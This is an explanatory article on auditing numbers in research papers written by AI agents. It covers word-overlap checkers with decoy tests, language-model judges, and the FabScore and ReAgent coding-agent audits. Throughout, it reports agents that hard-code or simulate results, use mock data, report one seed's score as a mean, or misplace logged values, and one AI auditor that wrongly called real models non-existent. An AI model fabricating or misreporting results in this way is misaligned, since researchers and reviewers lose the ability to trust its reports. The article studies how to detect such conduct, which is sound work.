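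### Numbers that no file contains

Some true claims match nothing in the record because the program never saved the numbers they report. If the program in the invented example had saved only the three accuracies 0.812, 0.824 and 0.806, their mean would be missing from the record. Comparisons, such as the gain of 2.3 percentage points over the baseline, are even less likely to have their own entry. The paper could truthfully report the same gain as a relative improvement of 2.9% (0.023 / 0.791) or as 11.0% fewer errors (0.023 / 0.209, since the baseline is wrong on 20.9% of images).

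The checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues does no arithmetic on stored values except conversion to percentages, so it can't support these claims unless a program saved the result. In the labelled sample of 211 results, annotators could not find six in the files. Some appeared to be values the agent had derived while writing and never saved, and others came from earlier literature.

If the auditor can combine stored values without restriction, it will find a match for almost any claim, so a match is close to worthless as evidence. Dividing each of 1,000 stored values by each of the others gives 999,000 ratios. If the values were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, about 1,400 of those ratios would correspond to an improvement that rounds to 2.9%. A false claim of 3.1% would have nearly as many matches. Records often contain far more than 1,000 numbers, and differences, averages and reductions in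 error add more candidates.

The auditor can avoid this by working out from the paper which two numbers the claim compares. If the claim is that the new method beats the baseline by 2.3 points, the auditor can trace 81.4 and 79.1 to the record separately and then subtract. The module in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* checks the arithmetic of differences, ratios, totals and percentages among the numbers that a paper prints, but like statcheck, it compares the paper only with itself. *AutoResearchClaw* narrows the search by saving the mean and standard deviation for each experimental condition in advance and comparing a claim only with values from the same condition. This works for means, but a gain over the baseline involves two conditions.

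Checking even a single subtraction requires some tolerance for rounding. Suppose the stored means were 0.8136 and 0.7914. The paper would correctly print 81.4 and 79.1, which differ by 2.3, while the difference between the stored values rounds to 2.2. The auditor should accept either figure, since both come from correct rounding. It also has to check whether a change is an improvement. The "3.3% improvement" in one of The AI Scientist's papers was correct as arithmetic, but the error measure had gone up.

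### Figures need their data

A plot shows values as positions on a page, and the LaTeX source usually contains only its image file's name. A checker that extracts numbers from the source therefore has nothing to compare for most curves and bars.

FabScore treats each figure as a separate claim. Its agent records the figure's label (for example, "Figure 3(a)") and caption, and lists each figure once even if the paper refers to it repeatedly. A saved image is not enough to verify the figure, because it could be left over from an earlier experiment. The auditing agent must either find a data file whose values match the figure or run a script that regenerates the data or the image. If the data file is missing but the code to create it exists, the agent must try that code first. This test would be useful for cases like the invented plot in one of The AI Scientist's papers, where an image exists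 but may have no data behind it.

Much remains unchecked. A figure with six curves counts as one claim, the same as a single table cell. For large data files, the agent's instructions are to confirm that the file exists, its dimensions are right and representative values agree. That check could easily miss two curves with swapped names or an altered stretch in the middle of one curve.

The agent also must not extract results from captions, even if they appear nowhere else in the paper. The instructions include the example of a caption with the claim that test accuracy stays above 98%, which the agent must discard. Many readers look at figures and captions first, so this rule can leave one of the most visible numbers in a paper unchecked.

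Running the plotting script isn't conclusive either, because a script with hard-coded values will draw the same picture every time.

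## Tracing a matching value to the right result

Once an auditor has a list of claims and a list of stored values, the simplest test is whether a claim's number occurs anywhere in the record. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this test on numbers they had deliberately made wrong. They took 1,351 claims from agent-written papers, raised the number in each by seven units in its last decimal place (so 0.8749 became 0.8756), and searched the agent's result files for the altered number. Nearly nine in ten matched a stored value.

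Matches are this common because papers report few digits and records hold many numbers. Only about 1,000 three-decimal values lie between 0 and 1, and a long experiment can store far more values than that in the same range. The test did no better on real errors, accepting 87% and 95% of the numbers that the record did not support in two sets of hand-labelled claims. An auditor therefore has to check both that a value exists in the record and which result it belongs to.

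### Where the unsupported numbers were

The papers came from *Into the Unknown*, whose instructions to the agents required every number to trace to a log entry. The benchmark's language-model judge still found numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85 of the 114 submissions that failed its integrity check. The judge's verdicts don't show where a wrong number came from, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 claims from 18 submissions by hand.

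For each claim, the annotator saw the sentence or table cell with the number highlighted, along with the three stored values that matched it best, and could open other files if needed. The checker's verdicts were in a separate file that nobody opened during labelling. Excluding the 45 settings and extraction errors left 211 real claims, of which 158 were traceable, 47 were misattributed and 6 were absent.

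Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the agent's files, but for something other than what the paper described. The team had over-sampled certified claims, so they weighted each labelled claim by the number of claims it represented. For example, if they had drawn 5 of a paper's 50 uncertified claims, each of the 5 would count ten times. With this weighting, the share falls to 81%.

The misattributed numbers fall into a few recurring patterns, with examples from the labelled papers:

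| Error | In the paper | In the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | Error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | 0.0453, a standard deviation from a different ablation run |
| Wrong method | Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | 0.99920, from the baseline run |
| Wrong aggregation | Mean relative error over three seeds | One seed's value, or the absolute error |
| Wrong condition | Error of 0.144 for a control model given raw input | 0.1437, from the model with a learned encoder |
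| Unrelated line | CNOT overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting, not result | Encoder result of 0.1000 | A value in a training configuration |

(An encoder turns raw input into a form that the rest of a model can use. Fidelity measures how close a simulated quantum state is to the intended one, and CNOT gates are basic operations of a quantum computer.)

The first four rows look like reporting slips. Each paper gives a real result, but from a neighbouring experiment or a different summary of the same experiment. An agent is unlikely to have copied a timer reading into a sentence about quantum gates, so that match is probably a coincidence and the true origin of the 1.57 is unknown.

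Coincidental matches like these weaken the headline figure. If about 87% of deliberately wrong values match something in the files, then 53 invented numbers would produce about 46 matches and 7 misses, almost exactly the observed 47 and 6. We can't tell from the split alone whether the agents misplaced real results or made numbers up. The comparison is rough because the altered values are close to reported ones, where stored numbers may be especially dense, so wholly invented numbers might match less often.

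The patterns are better evidence of misplacement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the cases were matches with unrelated lines, though they don't give a count for each pattern. The benchmark's judge also flagged hard-coded results in only 2 of the 135 submissions. Most of the 47 are probably real results in the wrong place, but the labels show only that the values were in the files.

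### How reliable the labels are

Both annotators belonged to the research team. The first labelled all 256 claims, and the second, who had not helped develop the labelling rules, independently labelled 48 of them. They chose the same label, out of four, for 45 of those 48 claims (kappa = 0.89).

That figure was calculated after the first annotator changed four labels. A consistency review done with an AI assistant had found that the annotator broke the written rules in those cases. With the original labels, kappa was 0.75. The second annotator had already chosen the corrected label in all four cases, so the corrections were probably right.

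The first annotator also relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels and agreed with them only 75% of the time. Every change was towards "misattributed", so the true number of misattributed claims may be somewhat higher than the original labels indicate.

These results come from nine agents working on fifteen problems in the computational and physical sciences. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of three coding agents found large differences in how often papers did not match their files, and the ratio of misplaced to missing numbers could vary just as much between agents. The six claims whose numbers were missing from the files are also too few to show much about how such numbers arise.

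### Scoring the words around a match

A person decides whether a stored 0.814 supports a claim by reading its label. The checker approximates this by counting shared words. It collects the content words around the claim into a set C, and the words in the stored value's label and file path into a set E. For a claim c and a stored entry e, the score is

s(c, e) = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words that the two sets share and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in both together. The score is 0 if they share no words and 1 if the sets are identical. An entry with a long, generic label may share a word or two with almost any claim, but its other words enlarge the union and pull the score down.

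In the invented example of the image classifier, suppose the table cell for 81.4 and its caption supply six words: new, method, mean, accuracy, test and images. The stored mean has the key path `new_method`, `accuracy`, `mean` in a file called `results`, which gives five words. The two sets share four words and contain seven distinct words in total, so the score is 4 / (√7 × √6), or about 0.62.

Now suppose the paper reports 82.4, the accuracy of the best single seed, as the mean. The label on that seed's entry has the words new, method, accuracy, seed and results. It shares three words with the claim, and together they contain eight distinct words, so the score is 3 / (√8 × √6), or about 0.43. The score is lower because the label lacks the word "mean", but it is far above 0.12, the lowest score the checker accepts. A checker that relied on word overlap alone would miss this error.

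When several entries match a claim's value, the checker scores each of them, ignoring the bulk data it flagged earlier, and keeps the highest score.

### Ten wrong values as a control

A score can also be high by accident. If a file holds hundreds of similar results under similar keys, almost any number in the right range will match one of them, and the matching key will share words with the claim. To find out how easily this happens, the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with the same surrounding words but a slightly different number. The decoy numbers differ from the original by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of the last decimal in each direction, so for 0.4583 they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

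The checker then counts the decoys that score at least as high as the real claim. If there are b of them, the calibration p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + 10)

If the claim beats every decoy, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. If one decoy ties with it, p is 2/11, or about 0.18. The checker requires p to be at most 0.1, so the claim has to beat all ten decoys.

The formula comes from permutation tests, in which a statistician reshuffles the data many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the original. The formula adds 1 to both counts to include the original arrangement. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which the formula gives an exact p-value, including that the permutations are random. The checker's decoys are ten fixed neighbours of the claim, so its p is better understood as a rank than as the probability of a false match.

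Protein researchers use a similar method when they have too many matches to check by hand. In *False discovery rates in spectral identification*, Jeong, Kim and Bandeira (2012) describe how researchers search with decoys to estimate the share of false identifications, and note that there is surprisingly little agreement on how to do it.

In the invented example, the ten decoys for the true claim of 81.4 run from 80.4 to 82.4 in steps of 0.2. They happen to include all three single-seed scores (81.2, 82.4 and 80.6). Each of those three matches an entry that scores 0.43. The true claim scores 0.62, higher than all ten decoys.

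For the false claim of 82.4, the lowest decoy is 81.4, the real mean. That decoy scores 0.62 against the claim's 0.43, so p is 2/11 and the claim fails. This is partly luck, because the decoys move in steps of 0.2 and would have missed a mean of 81.5. The claim would then have scored higher than every decoy, and the checker would have certified it.

### The three verdicts on two real claims

The checker gives one of three verdicts. A claim is "certified" if its score is at least 0.12 and it beats every decoy. It is "untraced" if its value matches nothing outside the bulk data. Any other claim is "unattributed", meaning the value occurs in the files but the checker could not identify its source. An unattributed claim isn't necessarily misattributed.

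Alfaqeeh and colleagues work through two claims from the labelled papers. One is that the half-chain entropy (a measure of how strongly the two halves of a quantum system are entangled) rises to 0.8749 bits. Two stored values round to that number. The better match is 0.87487 under the key `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a score of 0.38. No decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the claim. The annotator also labelled it traceable.

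The other claim is that an encoder for raw sensor data obtains 0.1000. This value matches 24 entries, since a stored 0.1 counts as 0.1000, so a plain search would accept the claim. The highest-scoring match is a setting in a training profile. Its score of 0.11 is below the threshold, so the claim is unattributed. The annotator labelled it misattributed.

The margin in the second case was only 0.01. One more shared word in the setting's label could have raised the score above 0.12, but the claim would still have had to score higher than its decoys.

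### How often a certified number was right

The team fixed both thresholds before labelling any claims, so they could not tune the thresholds to fit the labels. Of all 211 real claims, the checker certified 85, and annotators had labelled 78 of those traceable, which gives a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%).

Some of those labels came from ten submissions that the team used while developing the method. To test it on new material, the team froze the rules and then drew one unused submission from each of the nine agents. They dropped one submission before viewing its claims because the checker had not finished processing it. The other eight yielded 60 real claims. The checker certified 29 of them, and 27 of those were traceable, a precision of 93%. With so few claims, the true precision could be anywhere from 77% to 99%, and even that range assumes that claims from the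 same paper are independent.

Recall was much lower. After weighting, the checker certified 34% of the traceable claims in the held-out papers. In the half of the development claims that the team had reserved for testing, it certified 39% of the traceable ones. It certified about 23% of all real claims, leaving the rest for someone else to check.

Certification also shows only that a number comes from a recorded result. The checker could certify an accuracy measured on mock data, or one from a model that had seen the test images during training, so the experiment itself still needs review.

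### Which parts of the checker do the work

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested the checker with some of its parts removed. The last column of the table gives the share of the 1,351 altered values that each version accepted. Each altered value differs from the claim by seven units, an offset the decoy test does not use.

| Rule | Claims accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall, unweighted | Altered values accepted |
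|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere | 208 | 158 | 76% | 100% | 87.4% |
| Value occurs outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 77% | 100% | 71.7% |
| Outside bulk data, with a score of at least 0.12 | 103 | 95 | 92% | 60% | 18.9% |
| Outside bulk data, beats all ten decoys | 120 | 104 | 87% | 66% | 3.8% |
| Full checker | 85 | 78 | 92% | 49% | 1.3% |

A plain search accepted 208 of the 211 claims, so its precision is almost the same as the share of traceable claims in the sample. Accepting every claim would have given a precision of 75%.

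Almost all the gain in precision comes from the word-overlap score. Adding the decoy test removed 18 more claims, 17 of them traceable, so it did more harm than good on the labelled claims. But it also cut the share of altered values that passed from 18.9% to 1.3%, and a made-up number would resemble an altered value more than it would resemble a misplaced result.

Someone who expects mainly misplaced results could use the score alone and find more of the traceable claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues kept both parts to keep the checker from certifying values that don't exist. That seems the safer choice while the origin of many unsupported numbers is uncertain.

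Word overlap is a crude way to compare meanings, so the team also tried sentence embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share no words. On the 129 claims not used for tuning, embeddings without the decoy test accepted only 21, compared with 57 for the full checker. With the decoy test they accepted 54, but their precision dropped to 74%.

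The likely reason is that result files don't use ordinary language. For example, only one short token distinguishes `rel_l2_std`, a standard deviation, from `rel_l2_mean`, a mean. An embedding model trained on ordinary sentences may represent the two keys almost identically.

### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker left 126 of the 211 claims uncertified, and annotators labelled 80 of these traceable. A reader who took every uncertified number to be false would have been wrong 63% of the time. After weighting, this rate is 57% for the held-out papers and 72% for the development papers.

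The checker can also be treated as an error detector that flags every number it fails to certify. Its recall is then 87% (46 of the 53 unsupported numbers), but its precision is only 37%. It would be tolerable as a first filter, but most of its flags are wrong, so a flag alone would not justify calling a number unsupported.

To find out why the checker missed so many true claims, Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of them:

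- For 13 claims, the checker had found the right entry and it beat every decoy, but the score was just under 0.12. This typically happened when one sentence reported several numbers, because the words that described the others diluted the overlap.
- For 6 claims, the label matched but neighbouring values scored equally well, as happens in a dense grid of similar results.
- For 18 claims, a different entry scored highest, most often a log line or an entry with a generic key.

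None of these failures indicates whether the agent reported its results honestly. Many depend on how the agent named its results or how many numbers it put in a sentence.

Loosening the settings helps only somewhat. When the team removed the score threshold and let one decoy tie with or beat the claim, weighted recall on the held-out papers rose from 34% to 55%. But precision fell from 95% to 89%, and the checker certified 8.7% of the altered values, up from 1.3%.

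Other auditing projects have also found that an unverified number is not necessarily false. Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, compared 136 numerical claims in three machine-written medical papers with result tables they had locked against changes. They found an exact match for 54% of the claims. Another 35% were rounded or derived versions of a stored value, and 10% did not trace to any table. Treating every missing exact match as an error would have meant rejecting 62 numbers, 48 of which had a source. The test was small, and the developers ran it on their own system. They describe the 54% as a minimum for what a machine can check, not a measure of quality.

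Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, set out to audit 188 research repositories that AI agents had produced, but 92 lacked something the audit needed. In 79 the dataset or the trained model was unavailable, 10 had no source code and 3 had no report. The team classed all 92 as unverifiable instead of inconsistent. They warned that their error rates describe only the 96 repositories they could audit, which may differ from the rest.

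A missing match is more serious when the auditor knows the record is complete. *AutoResearchClaw* rejects a manuscript if a number in the abstract or the results section isn't among the values it saved from its own runs. A true mean should be among them, so its absence is a warning sign. The same rule would be too strict for a folder of files that an unknown agent has named arbitrarily.

### A language model given the same evidence

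A language model can recognise that "error" and `rel_l2` may refer to the same quantity, but the checker can't. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2026, the same evidence the annotators had started from. For each claim, the model received the labelling guide, the text around the number and the three best-matching entries, and had to choose one of the four labels. It had no access to the files or to anyone else's verdicts.

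The model found 95% of the traceable claims among the 211, and the checker found 49%. But the model also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. The checker certified only 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say the model accepts about three times as many misattributed claims as the checker.

That comparison makes the model look worse than it is, because it also accepted about twice as many claims in total. Of the 169 claims that it called traceable, 19 were not, which is an error rate of 11%. The checker's rate was 7 in 85, or 8%. On the 129 claims that the team had not used for tuning, the two rates are almost identical:

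| | Checker | Claude Opus 5.5 | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims accepted | 57 | 102 | 52 |
| Of these, not traceable | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Errors per accepted claim | 11% | 11% | 2% |
| Share of the 94 traceable claims found | 54% | 97% | 54% |

The error rates are equal partly because the sample contains an unusually large share of claims that the checker certified, though, and the model made very few errors on those. Among the claims that the checker left uncertified, 20% of the model's "traceable" answers were wrong, and most claims in a whole paper are of this harder kind. If the checker certifies 23% of a paper's claims, as the weighted estimate suggests, the same results imply an error rate of about 15% for the model, compared with 11% for the checker. That difference could easily be due to chance, since it is based on only 11 and 6 errors.

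Which auditor is better depends on what the reader needs. For someone who needs numbers to rely on, the claims each auditor accepts are about equally trustworthy, and the model accepts far more of them. For someone who wants to find errors, the model's rejections are much more informative. It rejected 42 of the 211 claims, and 34 of these were unsupported. The checker withheld certification from 46 unsupported claims, but also from 80 traceable ones. A reviewer with time to look at only a few dozen numbers would do better to start with the model's rejections, although these omit 19 misattributed numbers.

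The checker and the model together are more accurate than either alone. Of the 52 claims that both accepted, 51 were traceable. The model rejected another five that the checker had accepted, and none of these was traceable, so adding the model removed five of the checker's six errors without losing any traceable claims. The 95% confidence interval for the combined precision is 90% to 100%, so the real error rate could be several times the observed 2%.

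Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review. The checker is free to rerun and identifies the entry behind each certification, so a reader can look up the evidence. The model's verdicts agreed only moderately with the first annotator's (a kappa of 0.55 over the four labels), so they are better for choosing which claims a person should read first than for deciding whether a claim is correct.

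The checker also chose the model's evidence. It gave the model only three entries per claim, picked by the same word-overlap score that had put the wrong entry first for 18 of the 37 missed claims. If the right entry was not among the three, the model could not find it.

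## Coding agents that check a paper claim by claim

Unlike Claude Opus 5.5 in that test, a coding agent can search the record for itself. It can open any file, read the program that produced a number and, if necessary, run the program again. FabScore, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives this job to Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. (Hui Chen, its first author, was also first author of *MLR-Bench*.)

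Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" to mean any discrepancy between a paper and its code, or between the reported results and the code's output, including copying slips and programming errors.

### Six verdicts

Chen and colleagues have published an agent that extracts a paper's results as a list of claims. Without running anything, it first settles the claims it can from the code and the stored results. A claim moves to the execution stage only if reading didn't settle it and the paper's files include a program that could. In that stage, the agent must look for usable output from earlier runs before it starts a new one, and it may not change the original source files. A user can stop the agent before the execution stage.

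Each claim gets one of six verdicts. The examples in the table come from the invented paper about an image classifier, whose true mean accuracy was 0.814.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Code, stored results or a new run support the claim | 81.4, with 0.814 in the result file and the program that computed it |
| Data fabrication | The program used different data from the data in the paper | An accuracy measured on generated images instead of the named dataset |
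| Experiment fabrication | The code does something other than what the paper describes | An ablation accuracy of 80.2 that the code simply sets to 0.802 |
| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match the paper, but the number doesn't match the output | 82.4, the best seed's score, reported as the mean |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant code or output exists, but not enough to decide | 81.4, with 0.814 in a result file but no program that could have produced it |
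| No code files | The agent finds no relevant code | An ablation accuracy of 80.2, with no ablation code and no run |

The last two verdicts both count as "unverifiable". If several kinds of fabrication apply to one claim, the agent reports only the earliest, in the order data, experiment, result. For example, if the program tested generated images and the paper also reported the best seed's score as the mean, the claim would count as data fabrication, and the statistics would not include the wrong mean.

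FabScore classifies the 82.4 as fabricated, although it is a real score in the wrong place, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues would call misattributed. The agent's instructions describe such an error as a "deliberate mis-mapping", but matching numbers can't show that anyone did it deliberately. The ablation that nobody ran is only unverifiable, because the instructions forbid a fabrication verdict based solely on missing code. That rule is fair when the record may be incomplete, but it also means that a paper can avoid fabrication verdicts by including less code.

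### A result that differs from the stored file

One of the clearest cases is a paper by FARS, a fully automated research system from 2026. A results table in the paper shows the true positive rate (the share of real cases a detector finds) changing by about 10 percentage points in one configuration, but the results file for that configuration records a change of 2.2 points. The agent found no result file that supported a figure near 10 for any of the encryption methods in the study.

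The files therefore contradict the claim, and the value it gives is absent from them. Rounding can't turn 2.2 into "about 10", and the agent could see the conflict without repeating the experiment. The files don't show where the 10 came from.

The rule-based checker from the previous sections would have missed this error, because it skips whole numbers and the table prints the value as "~10pp".

Across all 144 papers, FabScore gave 206 claims the verdict "result fabrication". A Claude model then sorted these claims by cause, using FabScore's explanations. In 177 of them (85.9%), the paper conflicted with stored logs or other saved results. Running the code again exposed only 10.2%, and 2.9% were mathematically impossible.

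A rerun can also give a different number for reasons unrelated to the paper's honesty. Shen and colleagues describe a report that gave an image-quality score of 32.24, while their auditing system, ReAgent, obtained 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was actually a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last stage of the experiment. It recorded the check as blocked rather than a mismatch.

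### Rates by source

Chen and colleagues ran FabScore with Claude Code on papers from three automated systems and from Agents4Science, the conference for research by AI systems. Of the 6,978 claims, the agent verified 50.0%, could not verify 28.8% and judged 21.2% fabricated in the broad sense. The rates vary enormously between sources:

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabricated claim |
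|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The overall 21.2% depends on the mix of papers. The 27 rejected submissions contributed about half of all the fabricated claims, and FARS contributed five or six. A different mix could have produced almost any figure between 0.4% and 54%.

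The 11.7% fabrication rate for the accepted conference papers is misleadingly low because it is a share of all claims, and the agent could not decide about more than two thirds of them. Among the claims it did decide, 37% were fabricated, compared with 64% for the rejected papers and 14% for The AI Scientist. Chen and colleagues see a link between fabrication and rejection, which is plausible. But each group had only 27 papers, so the difference between the 59.3% of accepted papers and the 81.5% of rejected papers with fabricated claims could be due to chance.

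They also report that more than 70% of the conference submissions they checked contained a fabrication. Half of the papers in that sample had been accepted and half rejected. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions. Weighting the sample's fabrication rates for accepted and rejected papers by those proportions would give about 77%, if the sampled papers are typical. These are not purely machine-made papers, since authors described every stage of the work as at least 95% AI in only 23.3% of submissions.

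Chen and colleagues offer some explanations for the differences between systems that fit the data, but they did not test them. The AI Scientist had no data fabrications, which they attribute to its fixed datasets and code templates. They suggest that FARS did well because it uses more advanced models and divides the work among several agents. However, their own comparison lists the models behind FARS as unknown, so the claim that they are more advanced is a guess.

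### How many numbers disagree with the log

Only 177 of the 1,479 fabricated claims conflict with stored results, which is about 12% of the fabricated claims and 2.5% of all claims. The agent classified 1,174 of the fabricated claims as experiment fabrication, 206 as result fabrication and 99 as data fabrication.

This is an undercount because the priority rule hides a wrong number whenever the data or experiment is also at fault. Readers can't recover the hidden mismatches from the published totals.

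Claude Code did not always follow the rule, which makes the undercount a little smaller. When experts reviewed a sample of its verdicts, they moved 18 claims from result fabrication to experiment fabrication. Chen and colleagues think the agent tended to stop once it found a conflict between the log and the paper, without looking further into the code. Its label in those cases was wrong for FabScore's purposes, but the conflict may still have been real.

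The large experiment category mixes different problems. Hard-coded or simulated values account for 44.6% of it, formulas or metrics that the code implements incorrectly for 24.0%, and bugs that stop the code from running properly for 3.5%. Wrong formulas and bugs together make up more than a fifth of everything FabScore counts as fabricated, so the 21.2% fabrication rate overstates how many results AI systems invented.

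### What the experts confirmed

To test the verdicts, Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on 30 of the papers twice, once with Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6) and once with Codex (using GPT-5.4). Six people with experience of AI research reviewed all the claims that either agent had called fabricated. For each claim, two of them judged it separately, then discussed it and agreed on a verdict.

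| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claims called fabricated | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by the experts | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Confirmed claims with the right type of fabrication | 83.8% | 92.2% |

Claude Code's precision is impressive, though the test was easier than it sounds. The experts saw the agent's verdict and explanation next to the paper, so they were checking an argument instead of forming their own view. The 144 claims are also not independent. In the conference papers, FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in only 38 papers, an average of 27 each. One faulty script can make a whole table wrong, and an expert who accepts the explanation for the first cell will probably accept it for the rest.

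In 54 of its 67 false alarms, Codex reported an experiment fabrication where the experts thought there was too little evidence to decide. This is the same mistake as treating an uncertified number as false.

### What the agents missed

The experts checked only claims that an agent had flagged, because finding every fault in a paper by hand would have taken too much work. Chen and colleagues say they therefore have no figure for recall, but the two runs on the same papers allow a rough upper limit on it.

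Codex found 270 confirmed fabrications and Claude Code found 142. If the two agents worked from comparable lists of claims, Claude Code found at most about 53% of the fabrications (142 of 270), which assumes that Codex also found all 142. If their findings did not overlap, Claude Code found about 34% (142 of 412). Any fabrications that both agents missed would lower these percentages.

Each agent can extract its own claims, so their lists may differ. If Codex split the same tables and sentences into more claims, it would report more fabrications even if it noticed nothing that Claude Code overlooked. Comparing the agents on one shared list would settle this.

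Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because they considered precision critical. That is the right priority for deciding whether to accuse a particular paper, but it is less suitable for estimating how common the problem is, because an agent that misses half the faults will report about half the true rate. If the agent caught at most 53% of the faults across all 144 papers, the real share of fabricated claims would be about 40% or more.

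Another reason to suspect missed errors is that FabScore gave the verdict "result fabrication" to only 3.0% of the claims it checked, while the annotators working with Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no support for a quarter of the results they labelled. The comparison can't show how much FabScore overlooked, because the papers came from different systems and the priority rule must explain some of the gap.

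Shen and colleagues measured recall when they tested ReAgent. They could audit 96 repositories (the folders of code and results behind a report), and 28 of these had at least one inconsistency visible without running the code. To find the inconsistencies, three Claude models proposed possible problems, and three of the researchers checked each one. The team also inspected the repositories where the models had found nothing. They then compared three automatic auditors, all using GPT-5.4. The counts below are calculated from their published accuracy and recall.

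| Auditor | Repositories flagged | Of these, inconsistent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit, adapted from an earlier tool | 94 | 28 | 30% | 100% |
| Codex | 66 | 19 | 29% | 68% |
| ReAgent | 39 | 23 | 59% | 82% |

Since 29% of the repositories were inconsistent, flagging them at random would have been right 29% of the time. Codex's flags were no more accurate than that. Static-Audit found every problem only because it flagged nearly everything.

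Codex did much better in the FabScore test, with a precision of 80%, but that figure is for individual claims. The other test judged whole repositories, where a single false alarm among many claims is enough to flag the repository. In the FabScore test, Codex also had FabScore's long instructions, including the rule against treating missing code as fabrication.

ReAgent runs on the same model as Codex, so the improvement must come from how it organises the work. It first turns each claim into a structured record of the dataset, metric, settings and reported value. It then links that record to the part of the code that should produce the value before looking for conflicts. Even so, 16 of its 39 flags were wrong.

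All 96 repositories came from one system, AutoSOTA, and their faults differed from those in FabScore's papers. The researchers found hard-coded results in only one repository and made-up datasets in none. The most common problem, in ten repositories, was a method that worked differently from its description. An auditor's precision and recall on one system's papers may therefore be poor predictors of its performance on another's.

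### The Agents4Science code audits

Agents4Science also published audits of the code behind its submissions. Its *Paper Submissions* page describes each as "an agentic audit on the submitted codebase", and several of the reports name Claude Code as the auditor. Each report assesses the submission as a whole and doesn't give a verdict on every claim, but some compare individual numbers.

In one *Audit Summary*, the auditor checked an analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups have different averages. The paper gave the test statistic F as 78.68, and the program's output was 78.681736. The auditor also matched the results of two other tests and confirmed that standard statistical software had computed the values. A careful human reader would make the same comparison, and anyone can repeat it because the report includes the values from both the paper and the output.

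The overall ratings are harder to interpret because the auditor can give the same rating for missing evidence as for evidence against a paper. It rated submission 291 "critical" because the files included results but no program that could have produced them. FabScore's instructions would class such claims as unverifiable, not fabricated. The auditor also rated submission 295 "critical", but for hard-coded mock results, which are positive evidence against the paper.

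The audit of submission 284 contains a useful finding and a plain error. The submission describes *BadScientist*, a system that writes deliberately unsound papers to test whether AI reviewers will accept them. In the *Code Audit Report* (14 October 2025), the auditor noted that the results folder held only a note linking to an outside website. The submission also lacked the programs for calculating the paper's statistics. The auditor therefore correctly reported being unable to check figures such as the 67.0% acceptance rate for one of the system's strategies.

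But the auditor also listed as a critical problem that the code called OpenAI models named "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1", which it said did not exist. All four are real. GPT-5 was one of the conference's three AI reviewers, according to Bianchi and colleagues, and o4-mini was one of the models used in MLR-Agent. The auditor cited the names as a reason to doubt that the results could be reproduced, and advised reviewers to ask whether they were typos.

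The likely cause is that the auditor relied on what its model had learned in training. The report is from October 2025 but describes OpenAI's models "as of January 2025". The dates on two other audit reports also suggest this. The report on submission 157 is dated 15 October 2024, and the one on submission 197 just "2024", although the conference took place in October 2025.

These examples can't show how often the audits were wrong. Bianchi and colleagues describe the conference's automatic checks for invented references and for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers, but they don't mention the code audits. *BadScientist* won a best paper award despite its high-risk rating.

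The same mistake would be more serious in FabScore, where a model or dataset name that has never existed in its stated source is grounds for a fabrication verdict. Under the instructions, the agent should choose "insufficient evidence" if the name once existed and has since disappeared, but it still has to know, or look up, what has existed. In about 65 of the 1,479 fabricated claims, the agent judged a model or dataset to be wrong, unavailable or non-existent, and a person could check most of those names in a few minutes.

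## How far language-model judges can be trusted, with and without the logs

FabScore and ReAgent need released code. Most automatic reviewers read only the manuscript, and many of the faults described so far can't be seen there. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran AI scientist systems on tasks where they knew in advance which results were possible. They then measured how many faults a language model could find from the paper alone, and how many with the logs and code as well.

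They tested two open-source systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, a research assistant that can also run without human help.

### Experiments with a known limit

The systems' language models might have seen any public dataset during training, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each example is a row of symbols in four possible shapes and colours, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is labelled "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

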